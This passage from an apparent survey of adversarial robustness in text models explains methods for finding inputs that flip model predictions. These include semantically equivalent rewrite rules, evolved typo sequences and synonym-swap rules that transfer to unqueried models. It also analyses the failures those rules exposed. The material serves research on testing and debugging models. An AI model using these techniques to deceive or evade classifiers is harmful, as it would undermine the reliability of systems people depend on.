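La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, propose a definition of robustness that doesn't rely on equivalence. They criticize the usual approach in language processing, which borrows from work on images and requires a model to keep its prediction for every text whose word vectors are close to the original's. Words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", often have similar vectors, so this approach can require a model to treat them alike. It also covers only word-for-word swaps, not rewordings such as "an enjoyable thriller".

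Their alternative uses an imaginary judge, the oracle, which solves the task perfectly and rejects any text that doesn't belong to it. For film reviews, the oracle would reject a recipe. A linguistic rule is any systematic way of rewriting texts that produces results the oracle accepts. Such a rule may reverse the correct answer. Their main example is negation, which turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film".

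A model is robust to a rule if it does about as well on the rewritten texts as on the originals. If p is its performance on the originals, p′ its performance on a rewritten text and t a small tolerance, the condition is

average of p′ ≥ p − t

A model that scores 90% would need at least 85% on the rewritten texts if the tolerance is 5 points. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained 20 models of each of four small designs, which scored about 90% on ordinary film-review sentences. On sentences with negation, the four designs averaged between 40% and 48%, worse than guessing between two labels. BERT, a much larger pre-trained model, reached 79%. Training models to give stable predictions for nearby word vectors had inconsistent results and sometimes made them worse on these tests.

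This definition covers oversensitivity and also overstability, which a search for SEAs can't find. For example, a model that ignores the word "not" might never change its answer on a true paraphrase, yet it would fail the negation test.

The definition replaces the question of whether two sentences mean the same with the question of what the correct answer to the new one is. Someone still has to judge that, and it can be just as debatable. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska generated their test sentences from templates, and one template produces sentences like "This comedy movie is not very boring" with the label "positive". Many readers would call that faint praise at best, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings. Their tests also compare average accuracies, which can hide changes that cancel out.

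### People against the algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how often people and the algorithm could produce adversaries that other people would accept. They took 100 correctly predicted examples from visual question answering and 100 from sentiment analysis, and compared three ways of producing an adversary:

- **People alone.** Three online workers saw each example. Each had ten attempts at rewording it and learned immediately whether an attempt had changed the prediction. They then chose the successful rewording closest in meaning to the original.
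- **The algorithm alone.** It supplied the adversary with the highest semantic score.
- **People and the algorithm.** Workers saw the algorithm's five highest-scoring adversaries and picked the closest in meaning.

A separate group of workers then rated each adversary against its original, from 1 for "completely unrelated" to 5 for "exactly the same meaning". For questions about images they also saw the image. At least ten people rated each pair, and it counted as equivalent if the median rating was 4 or more. With three workers for each of 100 examples, this gave 300 comparisons per task:

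| Task | People alone | Algorithm alone | People choosing from the algorithm's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 101 (34%) | 108 (36%) | 135 (45%) |
| Film reviews | 76 (25%) | 78 (26%) | 99 (33%) |

The algorithm's small lead over people may be due to chance. The algorithm has one top choice per example, so its 108 successes are presumably 36 examples counted three times, and chance can easily move a rate based on 100 examples by five points. The gain from letting people choose is larger and appears in both tasks.

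Because the five candidates included the algorithm's first choice, that gain means that in at least 27 comparisons on images and 21 on reviews, the first choice failed the raters' test while a lower-ranked candidate passed. When the list contained an acceptable adversary, the semantic score ranked one first at most 80% of the time.

All of these rates understate how fragile the models were. Either the person or the algorithm succeeded in 155 of the 300 comparisons on images (52%) and 123 of the 300 on reviews (41%). A failure in the table can mean that no paraphrase changed the prediction or that the raters rejected the ones that did, and the published counts don't separate the two.

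### What each side missed

The algorithm and the people often succeeded on different examples. On images, the algorithm alone succeeded in 54 comparisons, the person alone in 47, and both in 54. On reviews, the algorithm alone succeeded in 47, the person alone in 45, and both in 31.

People missed tiny edits that the algorithm found. It changed "men" to "males" in "Where are the men?", "kind of meat" to "sort of meat" in another question, and "They are" to "They're" in a review. On average, its edits were about a third the size of people's on questions and a fifth the size on reviews. Someone trying to fool a model probably looks for a substantial rewording and doesn't think of contracting "They are", because the contraction wouldn't confuse a human reader.

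The algorithm missed rewordings that depend on the picture, like the suitcases on the shelf, because its translation models process only the text. It also missed changes in sentence structure, such as when one person turned "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?" and another replaced "this movie was a huge disappointment" with "this movie did not deliver what I hoped". The raters accepted the second rewording even though it is noticeably milder than the original.

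### How far to trust the ratings

These success rates are more meaningful than many later ones because people checked the adversarial examples. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) distinguishes an attack's ordinary success rate from its "real" one. The ordinary rate requires only a changed label and a high enough automatic similarity score, while the real rate also requires human judges to find the meaning intact. Ribeiro and colleagues report the real rate. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* likewise accounts for the correctness of rewritten examples in its scores.

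Still, the wording of the rating task may have helped the algorithm. Morris and colleagues argue that people asked about "similarity" may rate sentences highly when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They cite the 2018 experiment as one of the few that used human judges. That experiment's rating scale did mention meaning, which should have reduced the problem, but any remaining leniency towards small edits would favour the algorithm, because its edits were much smaller than people's.

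Using the median also makes the test more lenient. If six of ten raters give a pair a 4 and the other four give it a 1, the pair passes with a median of 4, though its average is 2.8. Morris and colleagues recommend asking raters directly whether the changes preserve the meaning and requiring an average of at least 4. On that question, TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of another synonym-swapping attack averaged 2.70. When they tightened TextFooler's limits to match human judgement better and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A stricter cutoff would also lower Ribeiro and colleagues' rates, but probably by less, since their adversaries had already passed a human check.

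Many researchers now use a language model as the judge, which is cheaper but has similar weaknesses. *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewriting test inputs, reports that a judge model rated all of its formatting changes as preserving meaning, but only 74% of its word-level edits. It also reports the size of each edit, because a judge might approve any text that looks nearly identical.

A judge can also wrongly accept a long rewording. In an example from *SPARTA* (2025), which tests models that locate objects in images, a description of the youngest person was changed to describe whoever would stand first if everyone lined up in order of birth. That person is the oldest, but language models rated such paraphrases as valid.

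Liang and colleagues compared their model judge with two human annotators. The judge accepted every pair that either annotator accepted, but one annotator rejected 23% of the pairs the judge accepted, and the other rejected 32%. Liang and colleagues still report an equivalence error rate of zero for their method, because the same judge filters the paraphrases and does the final scoring.

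## Turning single flipped predictions into rewrite rules

A search over a few thousand sentences can turn up thousands of adversaries, far more than anyone will read. Even someone who read them all may not see what they have in common. If a model changes its answer when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?", the cause could be a quirk of one photograph or a weakness that affects hundreds of questions. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore generalize the adversaries into rules and select a few rules for a person to review.

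A rule has the form r = (a → c). The antecedent a is the pattern to find, the consequent c is the text that replaces it, and r(x) is the sentence x after the replacement. If r is (movie → film), then r("Great movie!") is "Great film!" A rule replaces only the first match in a sentence, so "This movie is the best movie of the year" becomes "This film is the best movie of the year".

The procedure starts with a set X of sentences the model gets right and a budget B, the maximum number of rules the user will review. It collects adversaries for every sentence in X, proposes candidate rules from each adversary, discards candidates that change the meaning too often, and picks at most B of the rest. The user then accepts or rejects each one.

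### Proposing candidates

The change from "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" produces candidates in three steps:

1. The system finds the shortest unbroken stretch of words that turns one sentence into the other. Here that is a single word, which gives (What → Which).
2. It adds the word before, the word after, or both. "What" opens the sentence, so the only addition is (What color → Which color).
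3. It swaps words in the antecedent for part-of-speech tags, in every combination. This gives (What NOUN → Which NOUN), (WP color → Which color), (WP NOUN → Which NOUN) and several more. WP is the tag for question pronouns such as "what", "who" and "whom".

The tags come from spaCy, a free language-processing library that gives each word a coarse tag and a fine tag. The coarse tag VERB covers all verbs, while the fine tag VBZ covers only third-person singular verbs in the present tense, such as "is" and "has". Each word in an antecedent can therefore appear as itself, as its coarse tag or as its fine tag. That makes 3 versions of "What" and 3 × 3 = 9 versions of "What color", for a total of 12 candidates from one adversary. A one-word edit in the middle of a sentence has a neighbour on each side, so it can yield 3 + 9 + 9 + 27 = 48 candidates.

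A tag in the consequent is replaced by a copy of the word that the same tag matched in the antecedent. In (What NOUN → Which NOUN), the noun on the right is whatever noun matched on the left, so a tag can appear on the right only if it also appears on the left.

Tags let a rule apply to sentences that the search never rewrote, but the rule will be unsuitable for some of them. For example, (WP → Which) also matches "Who is holding the baby?" and produces "Which is holding the baby?" The proposal step does not prevent this.

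### Discarding rules that change the meaning

The filter keeps a rule if its rewrites are nearly always equivalent to the originals:

E[SemEq(x, r(x))] ≥ 1 − δ

E is the average, and SemEq is 1 if the semantic score reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so at least 90% of a rule's rewrites must score τ or higher.

The average must include only the sentences that contain the antecedent. If it included all of X, a rule that matched 5% of the sentences would pass even if it ruined every sentence it matched, because the other 95% would be unchanged.

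The rule (What → Which) fails this test. It works on "What color is it?" but turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" The slides from Ribeiro and colleagues include another bad rewrite, "Which was I thinking?" Suppose X has 1,000 questions with "what", and a noun comes next in 300 of them. Even if all 300 rewrites are good, the bare rule may produce good rewrites only 30% of the time. (What NOUN → Which NOUN) matches just the 300 and passes easily. The proposal step therefore includes neighbouring words, even though each added word makes a rule apply to fewer sentences.

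A rule that passes is only known to be safe for sentences like those in X. The rule (WP VBZ → WP's), found for questions about images, contracts "What has" and "Who is". But "makes" is also a VBZ, so the rule would turn "Who makes the bread?" into "Who's the bread?" It presumably passed because "is" or "has" nearly always follows "what" or "who" in questions about photographs.

The 90% also refers to all of a rule's rewrites, but only those that change a prediction matter for debugging. Suppose a rule rewrites 1,000 questions, changes the meaning of 100 and overturns 150 predictions. A change of meaning should often change the answer, so most of the 100 may be among the 150. In the worst case, two thirds of the apparent failures would come from questions whose meaning changed. The selection step reduces this problem by counting only rewrites that pass the threshold individually, but the published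 flip percentages count every prediction that becomes wrong.

### Choosing a small set

Many candidates will survive the filter, and many of them will be near duplicates. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the set R of at most B rules that makes this total as large as possible:

Σ_{x ∈ X} max_{r ∈ R} S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

SEA is 1 if the rewritten sentence is an adversary and 0 otherwise. Each sentence in X contributes the highest semantic score among the adversaries that the rules in the set produce for it, or zero if they produce none. A second rule that produces an adversary for the same sentence adds only the amount, if any, by which its score is higher.

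The following made-up example has three rules and five sentences. Each number is the score of the adversary that the rule produces, and a dash means the rule produces none.

| Rule | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Sentence 5 | Total alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | – | – | 2.2 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.9 | – | – | – | 1.85 |
| C | – | – | – | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

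The paper uses a greedy algorithm that picks one rule at a time, always choosing the rule that adds most to the total. With a budget of two, it starts with A, for 2.2. Adding B would gain only 0.15, because A already breaks sentences 1 and 2, and B would just raise sentence 1 from 0.9 to 0.95 and sentence 2 from 0.8 to 0.9. Adding C would gain 1.0, so the algorithm picks C next and the total is 3.2. Picking the two rules with the highest individual totals would instead give A and B, for a combined total of 0.95 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.35.

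The same arithmetic removes rules that are special cases of others. Once (What NOUN → Which NOUN) is in the set, (What type → Which type) produces sentences that the set already covers, with the same scores, so its gain is zero.

### What the greedy guarantee covers

Trying every possible set is infeasible, because there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 rules from 1,000. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The greedy algorithm still comes with a guarantee, because the total has two properties.

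The total is monotone, meaning that adding a rule never lowers it, because the best score for a sentence can't fall when there are more rules to choose from. It is also submodular, meaning that a rule never adds more to a set than it would to part of that set. For example, B adds 1.85 on its own but only 0.15 once A is in the set.

Chen (2019) proves both properties in *Lecture 4* for a formula of the same form from banking. A company wants to open accounts at k banks and pay each creditor from whichever of them takes longest to clear the cheque, so that its money earns interest for longer. The banks correspond to rules, the creditors to sentences, and the clearing times to scores. For each creditor, the gain from a new bank is its clearing time minus the longest so far, or zero if that is negative. The longest time never falls as the company opens more accounts, so the gain from adding a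 given bank cannot grow.

Ribeiro explained the guarantee in a 2015 post, *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization*. At each step, the gap is the difference between the total for the best possible set of B rules and the current total. Adding all B of those rules to the current set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, their separate gains must add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them closes at least 1/B of it. The greedy choice gains at least as much as that rule, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/B of the gap. After B steps, at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy set's total is therefore at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best set's total.

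The greedy algorithm does not always find the best set of rules. Suppose all scores are 1 and the budget is two rules. One rule flips the model's predictions on sentences 1, 2 and 3, another on 4, 5 and 6, and a third on 1, 2, 4 and 5. The algorithm picks the third rule first because it flips the most predictions. Adding either of the other rules brings the total to five, but the first two rules together would have flipped all six.

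The guarantee compares the greedy set only with other sets of candidates that passed the filter. If the translation models never produce a certain kind of rewording, even the best possible set misses it. The total is also calculated from the semantic scores whether or not they are accurate, so a set of bad rules with high scores can be close to optimal. 63% of the total may not be 63% of the failures, because one adversary with a score of 1 adds more to the total than nine with a score of 0.1 each.

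The total also favours rules that apply often. Nie makes a related complaint about the published flip percentages. The rule (color → colour) overturns 2.2% of the correct predictions on questions about images, but if only 2.2% of those questions contain "color", it overturns the prediction on every question it matches. With equal scores, it would still rank below a rule that matched half of all questions and overturned 5% of the predictions on them, or 2.5% overall. This order is right for reducing the total number of errors, but a developer who wants to know which wordings fail most often would prefer the failure rate among matching sentences.

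### Human review and the rejected rules

The user reviews the selected rules one at a time. In the experiment with experts, the system recomputed the remaining set whenever someone rejected a rule. In the example above, B looks useless while A is in the set. If the user rejects A because it changes the meaning, B becomes the best rule left, with a gain of 1.85.

The experts rejected more than half of the rules they saw for questions about images. Ribeiro and colleagues give some examples:

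| Rejected rule | Original question | Rewritten question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on → in | What is on the background? | What is in the background? | A building | Mountains |
| on → in | What is on? | What is in? | Lights | The television |
| VBP → is | Where are the water bottles? | Where is the water bottles? | Table | Vending machine |
| VERB on → VERB | What are the planes parked on? | What are the planes parked? | Concrete | Landing strip |

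The second row changes the meaning, because "What is on?" is about what is switched on and "What is in?" isn't. The first row is less clear. "On the background" is slightly odd English, and the rewrite arguably corrects it while probably keeping the question the same. Judged on that pair alone, (on → in) reveals a real fault in the model. But a user can only accept or reject the whole rule, so rejecting it for the bad rewrites also discards the good ones.

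The rule (VBP → is) is hard for a different reason. VBP is the tag for present-tense verbs that are not third-person singular, such as "are". "Where is the water bottles?" is ungrammatical but easy to understand, and plenty of people write this way. A developer whose users include English learners might well want to know that the model fails on it. But "do" can also be a VBP, so the rule would turn "Where do the people sit?" into "Where is the people sit?"

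Reading examples is also a weak check on a 90% standard. If a rule ruins one rewrite in ten, someone who reads ten at random has about a 35% chance of seeing no bad ones.

### One scorer at every step

The translation models generate the paraphrases, and their probabilities also determine which paraphrases count as equivalent, which rules pass the filter and how much weight each adversary gets in the selection. Random errors would mostly average out over the many sentences that a rule rewrites, but consistent errors won't. For example, the score penalizes preposition changes too little, so a swap of "on" for "in" can appear often among the paraphrases, pass the filter and carry a high weight.

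The search for high-impact rules makes this worse. A rule that changes the meaning of many questions tends to change many predictions, because a working model should answer a different question differently. The selection step therefore favours rules that passed the filter by mistake. The high rejection rate for image questions fits this explanation, but doesn't prove it.

The threshold is also poorly suited to the filter. The researchers fitted it to paraphrases that the translation models produced, but the filter applies it to sentences produced by rules, including many that those models would never output. Most rules also change only a word or two, and the threshold is low enough to allow several replaced words. "Which is he doing?" must have scored below it, so the filter catches very unnatural English, but it is much less likely to catch a fluent sentence with a slightly different meaning.

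The rules need a check that doesn't depend on the translation models. The experts provided one, and *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* provides another for rules applied to factual claims.

*Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) shows the risk of having no filter. It collects word swaps that changed a classifier's decision and generalizes them with a slot for the following noun. The rule (small NOUN → tiny NOUN) is reasonable, but (first NOUN → second NOUN) is not. The paper describes the meaning as not completely changed, but a director's second film is a different film from the first. The rule (good NOUN → fantastic NOUN) is also doubtful, because the decisions changed from negative to positive, and replacing "good" with "fantastic" is a legitimate reason for a classifier to move in that direction.

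### The cost in queries

Finding the rules takes many queries to the model under test. With 5,000 sentences and up to 50 paraphrases of each, the search for adversaries needs up to 250,000 queries. If 500 rules then survive the filter and each matches 200 sentences, the system needs another 100,000 queries to test which predictions they change. Filtering the rules before this test saves queries, because the filter uses only the translation models. The selection step needs no further queries if the system stores the test results. Hundreds of thousands of predictions take little compute with a fastText classifier, but they could be expensive with a large language model behind a paid interface.

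Most of the work comes at the beginning, though. Once a rule exists, testing it on a new sentence takes one query for the original and one for the rewrite, and a developer can rerun the same rules on every new version of a model.

### What one replacement can't express

A rule replaces one unbroken stretch of text, so an adversary that differs from the original in two places is hard to generalize. When "Today the graphics are crap" became "Today, graphics are bullshit", the shortest stretch covering both edits ran from "the" to "crap". The resulting rule would match almost no other review, even with tags for some words. The system could in principle split such an adversary into two rules, but then it would have to find out which edit changed the prediction.

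Rules of this form also can't move a phrase of unknown length. Turning "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?" requires copying the whole phrase "the blue van", but a tag stands for only one word. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* includes a rewrite that turns "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt", moving the movie's title from the front to the end. This requires a template with slots for whole phrases.

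A rule can't set conditions beyond the words it matches, either. The rule (What NOUN → Which NOUN) works for "What color is the jet?" but turns "What time is it?" into the odd "Which time is it?" An exception for "time" would fix this, but the notation can't express one. These limits do make the rules easy to read, and a reviewer needs to understand each rule at a glance.

### Evolving sequences of typos

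Li, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification*, looked for general rules without starting from individual adversaries. Each universal rule is a sequence of small spelling edits. One kind of edit swaps two given letters ("rock" becomes "rcok"), another deletes the second letter of a given pair ("Woody" becomes "Wody"), and a third inserts a letter after a given pair ("film" becomes "filam"). The program applies the edits in order, skips any that don't match the text, and stops after five changes.

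A single edit caused their film-review classifier to make a mistake at most 3% of the time, mostly because the letters it looked for often didn't occur in the text. The researchers therefore evolved a population of edits. In each generation, the program combined random edits into rules and tested them on the reviews. It scored each edit separately on how often rules containing it changed the classification and how often the edit found a match. It then replaced the worst 20% on each score with new random edits. After 100 generations, the best rule caused misclassification on 38.67% of the reviews, compared with 9.29% for a random search. On a second network it reached just over 20%.

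Matching remained a problem even for long rules. A rule with a sequence of 30 edits altered 94% of the reviews, but only 26% received all five changes.

Only the limit of five changes protects the meaning. The edit that turns "Woody" into "Wody" also turns "good" into "god". Most readers would still understand "a god film", but the word that carried the opinion has become a different word. The results are also of little use for debugging, because a sequence of 30 letter edits shows little beyond a general weakness to typos. A developer who learns that (What NOUN → Which NOUN) breaks a model knows what kind of question to add to the training data.

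### Distilling synonym swaps from many models

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, wanted rules that would fool models they had never queried. They trained 63 text classifiers of various designs, including BERT and two of its relatives. Adversarial examples made for one model often fail on another. On news articles, they worked about 35% of the time on average. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm to pick six models whose combined weaknesses were typical of the whole pool, and derived their rules from those six:

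1. For each training example, they replace each word in turn with each of its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, that has the same part of speech.
2. They record how far each swap lowers the six models' average score for the correct label and raises their scores for the other labels.
3. They average these changes over all examples with the same label and the same swap. The result is the rule's priority.

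If replacing "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews lowers the positive score by 1.5 and raises the negative score by 1.2, the rule (average → mediocre) has a priority of 2.7 for positive reviews. To attack a new text, the program applies the matching rules in order of priority, changing at most 30% of the words.

Averaged over all 63 models, the rules succeeded on 69.0% of news articles and 87.7% of film reviews without querying the models under attack. Two algorithms that attacked each model directly succeeded on 69.1% and 82.4% of news articles and 92.0% and 95.8% of reviews, but they averaged about 98 to 381 queries per text. The rules were much weaker against BERT and its relatives, succeeding on 33.0% of news articles and 58.3% of reviews, while the stronger direct attack reached 65.5% and 92.8%.

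These averages include the six source models that helped produce the rules, since those models were in the pool of 63. Yuan and colleagues also repeated the whole process for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, this time testing the rules on three models from outside the pool. The rules succeeded 68.4% to 73.8% of the time, about as often as TextFooler, which needed around 24 queries per example.

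These rates aren't comparable with the few percent of predictions that a single SEAR flips. This attack uses the correct label to choose its swaps and can change nearly a third of the text, while a SEAR makes one replacement without using the label.

The rules transfer so well partly because of the training data. The researchers also ranked swaps without any model, using only how strongly each word is associated with each label in the training set. These rules still succeeded on 39.6% of news articles and 79.0% of film reviews. "Excruciating" and "harrowing" are listed as synonyms, but in the training reviews "excruciating" goes with negative labels and "harrowing" mostly with positive ones. Any model trained on those reviews is likely to learn this difference, which is partly real in film reviews because critics do use "harrowing" as praise.

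This casts doubt on how many of the successful attacks expose model failures. "Mediocre" is harsher than "average", so it is reasonable for a classifier's prediction to become less positive when "mediocre" replaces "average". One of the news items that fooled all 63 models has "Chairman Bush" in place of "President Bush". Yuan and colleagues note that they have many more rules than Ribeiro and colleagues, which makes it impractical to review each one by hand. The main safeguard for meaning is therefore a synonym dictionary that ignores context.

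## What the rules exposed in question answering and sentiment models

Most of the rules that Ribeiro and colleagues found are everyday edits, such as a contraction or a British spelling. A flip is a correct prediction that becomes wrong once a rule rewrites the input. The paper gives each rule a flip rate, which is the number of flips divided by the number of validation examples that the model originally got right.

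### Reading comprehension

These are the main rules for BiDAF, the model that picks an answer out of a paragraph. VBD is the tag for past-tense verbs.

| Rule | Flip rate | Rewritten question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ? → ?? | 3% | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km | more than 1,050,000 |
| What VBZ → What's | 2% | What's the NASUWT? | Trade unions | Teachers in Wales |
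| What VERB → So what VERB | 2% | So what is a new trend in teaching? | Co-teaching | educational institutions |
| What VBD → And what VBD | 2% | And what was Kenneth Swezey's job? | journalist | sleep |
| What NOUN → Which NOUN | 1% | Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal | wool |

Doubling the question mark overturned 202 correct answers. In the Rhine example, the extra character changed the model's answer from the river's length to the population of Cologne, which the paragraph also gives. A narrower contraction rule, (WP is → WP's), overturned 70 answers, or 1%.

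Ribeiro and colleagues take the "So what" and "And what" rules as a sign that the model handles conversational style poorly. They don't explain why such small additions cause errors, but BiDAF's design suggests a mechanism. A recurrent network reads the question in both directions, so an extra token at either end can change the vector of every other word. Those vectors help determine what kind of answer the model selects. Seo and colleagues found that the vector for "When" lay closest to those for years in the paragraph, "Where" to places and "Who" to people's names. These matches were much weaker before the recurrent network processed the words.

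An unfamiliar opening could therefore make the model fail to identify the kind of answer the question calls for. That would explain why it gave "sleep" as someone's job. It doesn't explain the Rhine error, where the model still returned a number, but the wrong one.

Contractions may cause trouble because standard tokenizers split "What's" into "What" and "'s", which is also the possessive ending in "Tesla's". If the possessive is more common in the training data, the model has mostly learned to treat "'s" as a possessive rather than a verb.

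### Questions about images

The visual question answering model has some of the same weaknesses. ADV is the tag for adverbs, which here covers "where" and "how".

| Rule | Flip rate | Rewritten question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What NOUN → Which NOUN | 3.9% | Which kind of floor is it? | Wood | Marble |
| WP VBZ → WP's | 3.3% | Who's holding the baby? | Woman | Man |
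| color → colour | 2.2% | What colour is the jet? | Gray | Blue |
| ADV is → ADV's | 2.1% | Where's the jet? | Sky | Airport |

In another example from Ribeiro and colleagues, replacing "What" with "Which" in "What type of road sign is shown?" changed the answer from "STOP" to "Do not Enter". Together, the four rules flip more than 10% of the predictions. Their separate rates add up to 11.5%, so they mostly affect different questions.

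The cause of the "which" failures is fairly clear. No question in the model's training data begins with that word, and the model's design makes the gap worse. Zhu and colleagues' network represents each word as a position in a vocabulary list and learns a vector for that position from the training questions alone. A word that is missing or very rare in those questions never gets a useful vector, even if its meaning is close to that of "what".

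BiDAF starts from pre-trained word vectors and also uses the spelling of each word, and its training data includes "which" questions. The same rule flips only 1% of its answers. This fits the explanation, but the datasets may also contribute to the difference. Questions about photographs may begin with "what color" or "what kind" more often than questions about Wikipedia articles, which would give the rule more chances to cause an error.

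The model fails on British spelling in a similar way. "Color" and "colour" are unrelated entries in its vocabulary list, so the network can't use the similarity in their spelling. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect an American bias in the data collection, which is plausible because Zhu and colleagues hired their question writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many workers are American.

The model still names a color when it has no good vector for "colour", probably because the questions are multiple-choice. Workers wrote three plausible wrong answers for each question without seeing the image, so the options for a question about color are presumably all colors. A model that got no information from the question would still pick a color, and would be right about a quarter of the time by chance. The flip rate therefore understates how often a rewrite disrupts the model's processing of the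 question.

Ribeiro and colleagues offer no explanation for the contractions. Paid workers typed the questions for both question-answering datasets into a form, and Zhu and colleagues told their workers to be concise and unambiguous. The workers may have written more formally than people speak. Counting the contractions in the training questions would test this.

### Film reviews

For the sentiment classifier, DET is the tag for determiners such as "the".

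| Rule | Flip rate | Rewritten review | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is → was | 4% | Ray Charles was legendary. | positive | negative |
| movie → film | 2% | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | negative | positive |
| film → movie | 1% | Excellent movie. | positive | negative |
| this → that | 1% | Now that is a movie I really dislike. | negative | positive |
| DET NOUN is → it is | 1% | It is terrible | negative | positive |

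In the examples, changing "movie" to "film" flips the classifier's prediction for one review from negative to positive, and the reverse change flips another from positive to negative. This would be expected if the classifier had learned to associate "film" with praise.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, found this association in IMDB film reviews, where "film" goes with high ratings and "movie" with low ones. Their classifier gives each word a coefficient, and positive values count towards a positive label. "Good" had a coefficient of 0.231 and "movie" had −0.236, so the two words nearly cancelled out and the classifier labelled "Really good movie" as negative.

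They then added copies of the training sentences with the opinion words replaced by antonyms and the labels reversed. For example, they added "Fantastic movie" as a positive counterpart to "Terrible movie". After retraining, the coefficients were 0.028 for "movie" and 0.714 for "good", and the model classified the sentence as positive. This is good evidence that the imbalance in the training data had caused the error. It is only indirect evidence about the fastText model, which was trained on different reviews, but that model also ends in a linear classifier and can learn the same kind of association.

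### An invented example of a flip

The following illustration uses made-up numbers and ignores word pairs. If v₁ to vₙ are the word vectors that fastText averages and w is the weight vector of its linear classifier, then

score = w · (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n = (w · v₁ + … + w · vₙ) / n

Each word therefore contributes a fixed amount, w · v, whatever the other words are. Suppose that a score above zero means "positive" and that "this" contributes 0.3, "movie" −0.3, "film" 0.3, "drags" −0.4 and "stinks" −2.0.

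| Sentence | Sum of contributions | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| This movie drags | −0.4 | −0.13 | negative |
| This film drags | 0.2 | 0.07 | positive |
| This movie stinks | −2.0 | −0.67 | negative |
| This film stinks | −1.4 | −0.47 | negative |

Replacing "movie" with "film" always raises the sum by 0.6. This flips a negative prediction only if the sum was between −0.6 and 0, near the boundary between the two labels. Most sentences are further from the boundary, so a rule can expose a real bias and still flip only 1% or 2% of predictions.

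Ribeiro and colleagues were surprised that the rules flipped predictions on strongly worded reviews such as "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked", which should be far from the decision boundary. The change of domain may explain it. The classifier learned from Rotten Tomatoes sentences, which come largely from professional critics, and critics seldom write "sucked" or "10 out of 10". A word that rarely appears in training has little effect on the prediction, so "film" or "movie" can determine the label. Running the same rules on held-out Rotten Tomatoes sentences would show how much of the fragility comes from the change of domain.

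### Whether "was" and "that" are neutral

The rule (is → was) has the highest flip rate on reviews, but it is also one of the easiest to dispute because, strictly speaking, it changes the meaning. Bhagat and Hovy's annotators did not accept some tense changes as paraphrases.

Tense also carries some information about opinion. *Sex, Drugs, and Sushi Rolls* (Jurafsky and Matsumoto, 2017) ranks the words that best distinguish one-star restaurant reviews from five-star ones. "Was" came second, behind "worst" and ahead of "not" and "bad". One-star reviewers tend to use the past tense to recount what went wrong, such as how long they waited and what the manager said. A classifier that treats "was" as weak evidence of a bad review could therefore be relying on a real pattern in how people write reviews.

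According to *Verb Tense* (2016), the present tense also makes a review more persuasive because it suggests the writer is more certain. So "It was a really good show to watch" may be slightly weaker praise than "It is a really good show to watch".

None of this justifies a negative label for "Ray Charles was legendary". Weak evidence should make a classifier slightly less confident and change its decision only when the rest of the sentence is nearly neutral. The test sentences all express a clear opinion, so most of these flips are real errors. The classifier gives "was" too much weight compared with words like "legendary".

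The case for (this → that) is similar. Potts and Schwarz (2010), in *Affective 'this'*, build on the linguist Robin Lakoff's observation that speakers use "this" to draw the listener into a shared feeling, as in "This Henry Kissinger is really something!" "That" also has emotional uses, but their sense is subtly different. In *Affective demonstratives for everyone*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Potts reports, based on over 110,000 online reviews, that "this" before a noun reliably signals heightened emotion.

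That finding is about how strongly the writer feels, not whether the feeling is good or bad, so it gives a classifier no reason to move "Now that is a movie I really dislike" from negative to positive. A better objection is that "that movie" could refer to a film other than the one under review, as it might in "The camera really likes her in that movie".

The fastText model also has one vector for "that", whether the word points to a film or introduces a clause, as in "I think that it works", so what it learned from one use affects the other. In Jurafsky and Matsumoto's restaurant data, the clause-introducing "that" is among the fifty words most typical of one-star reviews, but here "that" pushed a negative film review towards positive. Associations from restaurant reviews evidently don't always hold for films, so the finding about "was" may not fully carry over either.

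The pronoun rule more obviously fails to preserve meaning. It turns "The dialog is atrocious" into "It is atrocious", which extends the complaint from the dialogue to the whole film. The correct label is still negative, though, so the classifier is wrong to flip its prediction.

### What a flip rate measures

Nie's point that a flip rate doesn't show how many examples a rule matches also matters when comparing the rules for BiDAF. Nearly every question ends in a question mark, so the 3% flip rate of (? → ??) is also roughly its failure rate on the questions it matches. The rule (What NOUN → Which NOUN) flips only 1% of BiDAF's answers, but it matches far fewer questions. If it matched 5% of all questions, BiDAF would fail on one in five of those.

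The published counts confirm that the percentages are shares of the correct answers. Seo and colleagues report that BiDAF gives an exactly correct answer to 67.7% of about 10,000 development questions, or roughly 6,800. Doubling the question mark flipped 202 answers, which is 3.0% of the correct ones but 2% of all the questions.

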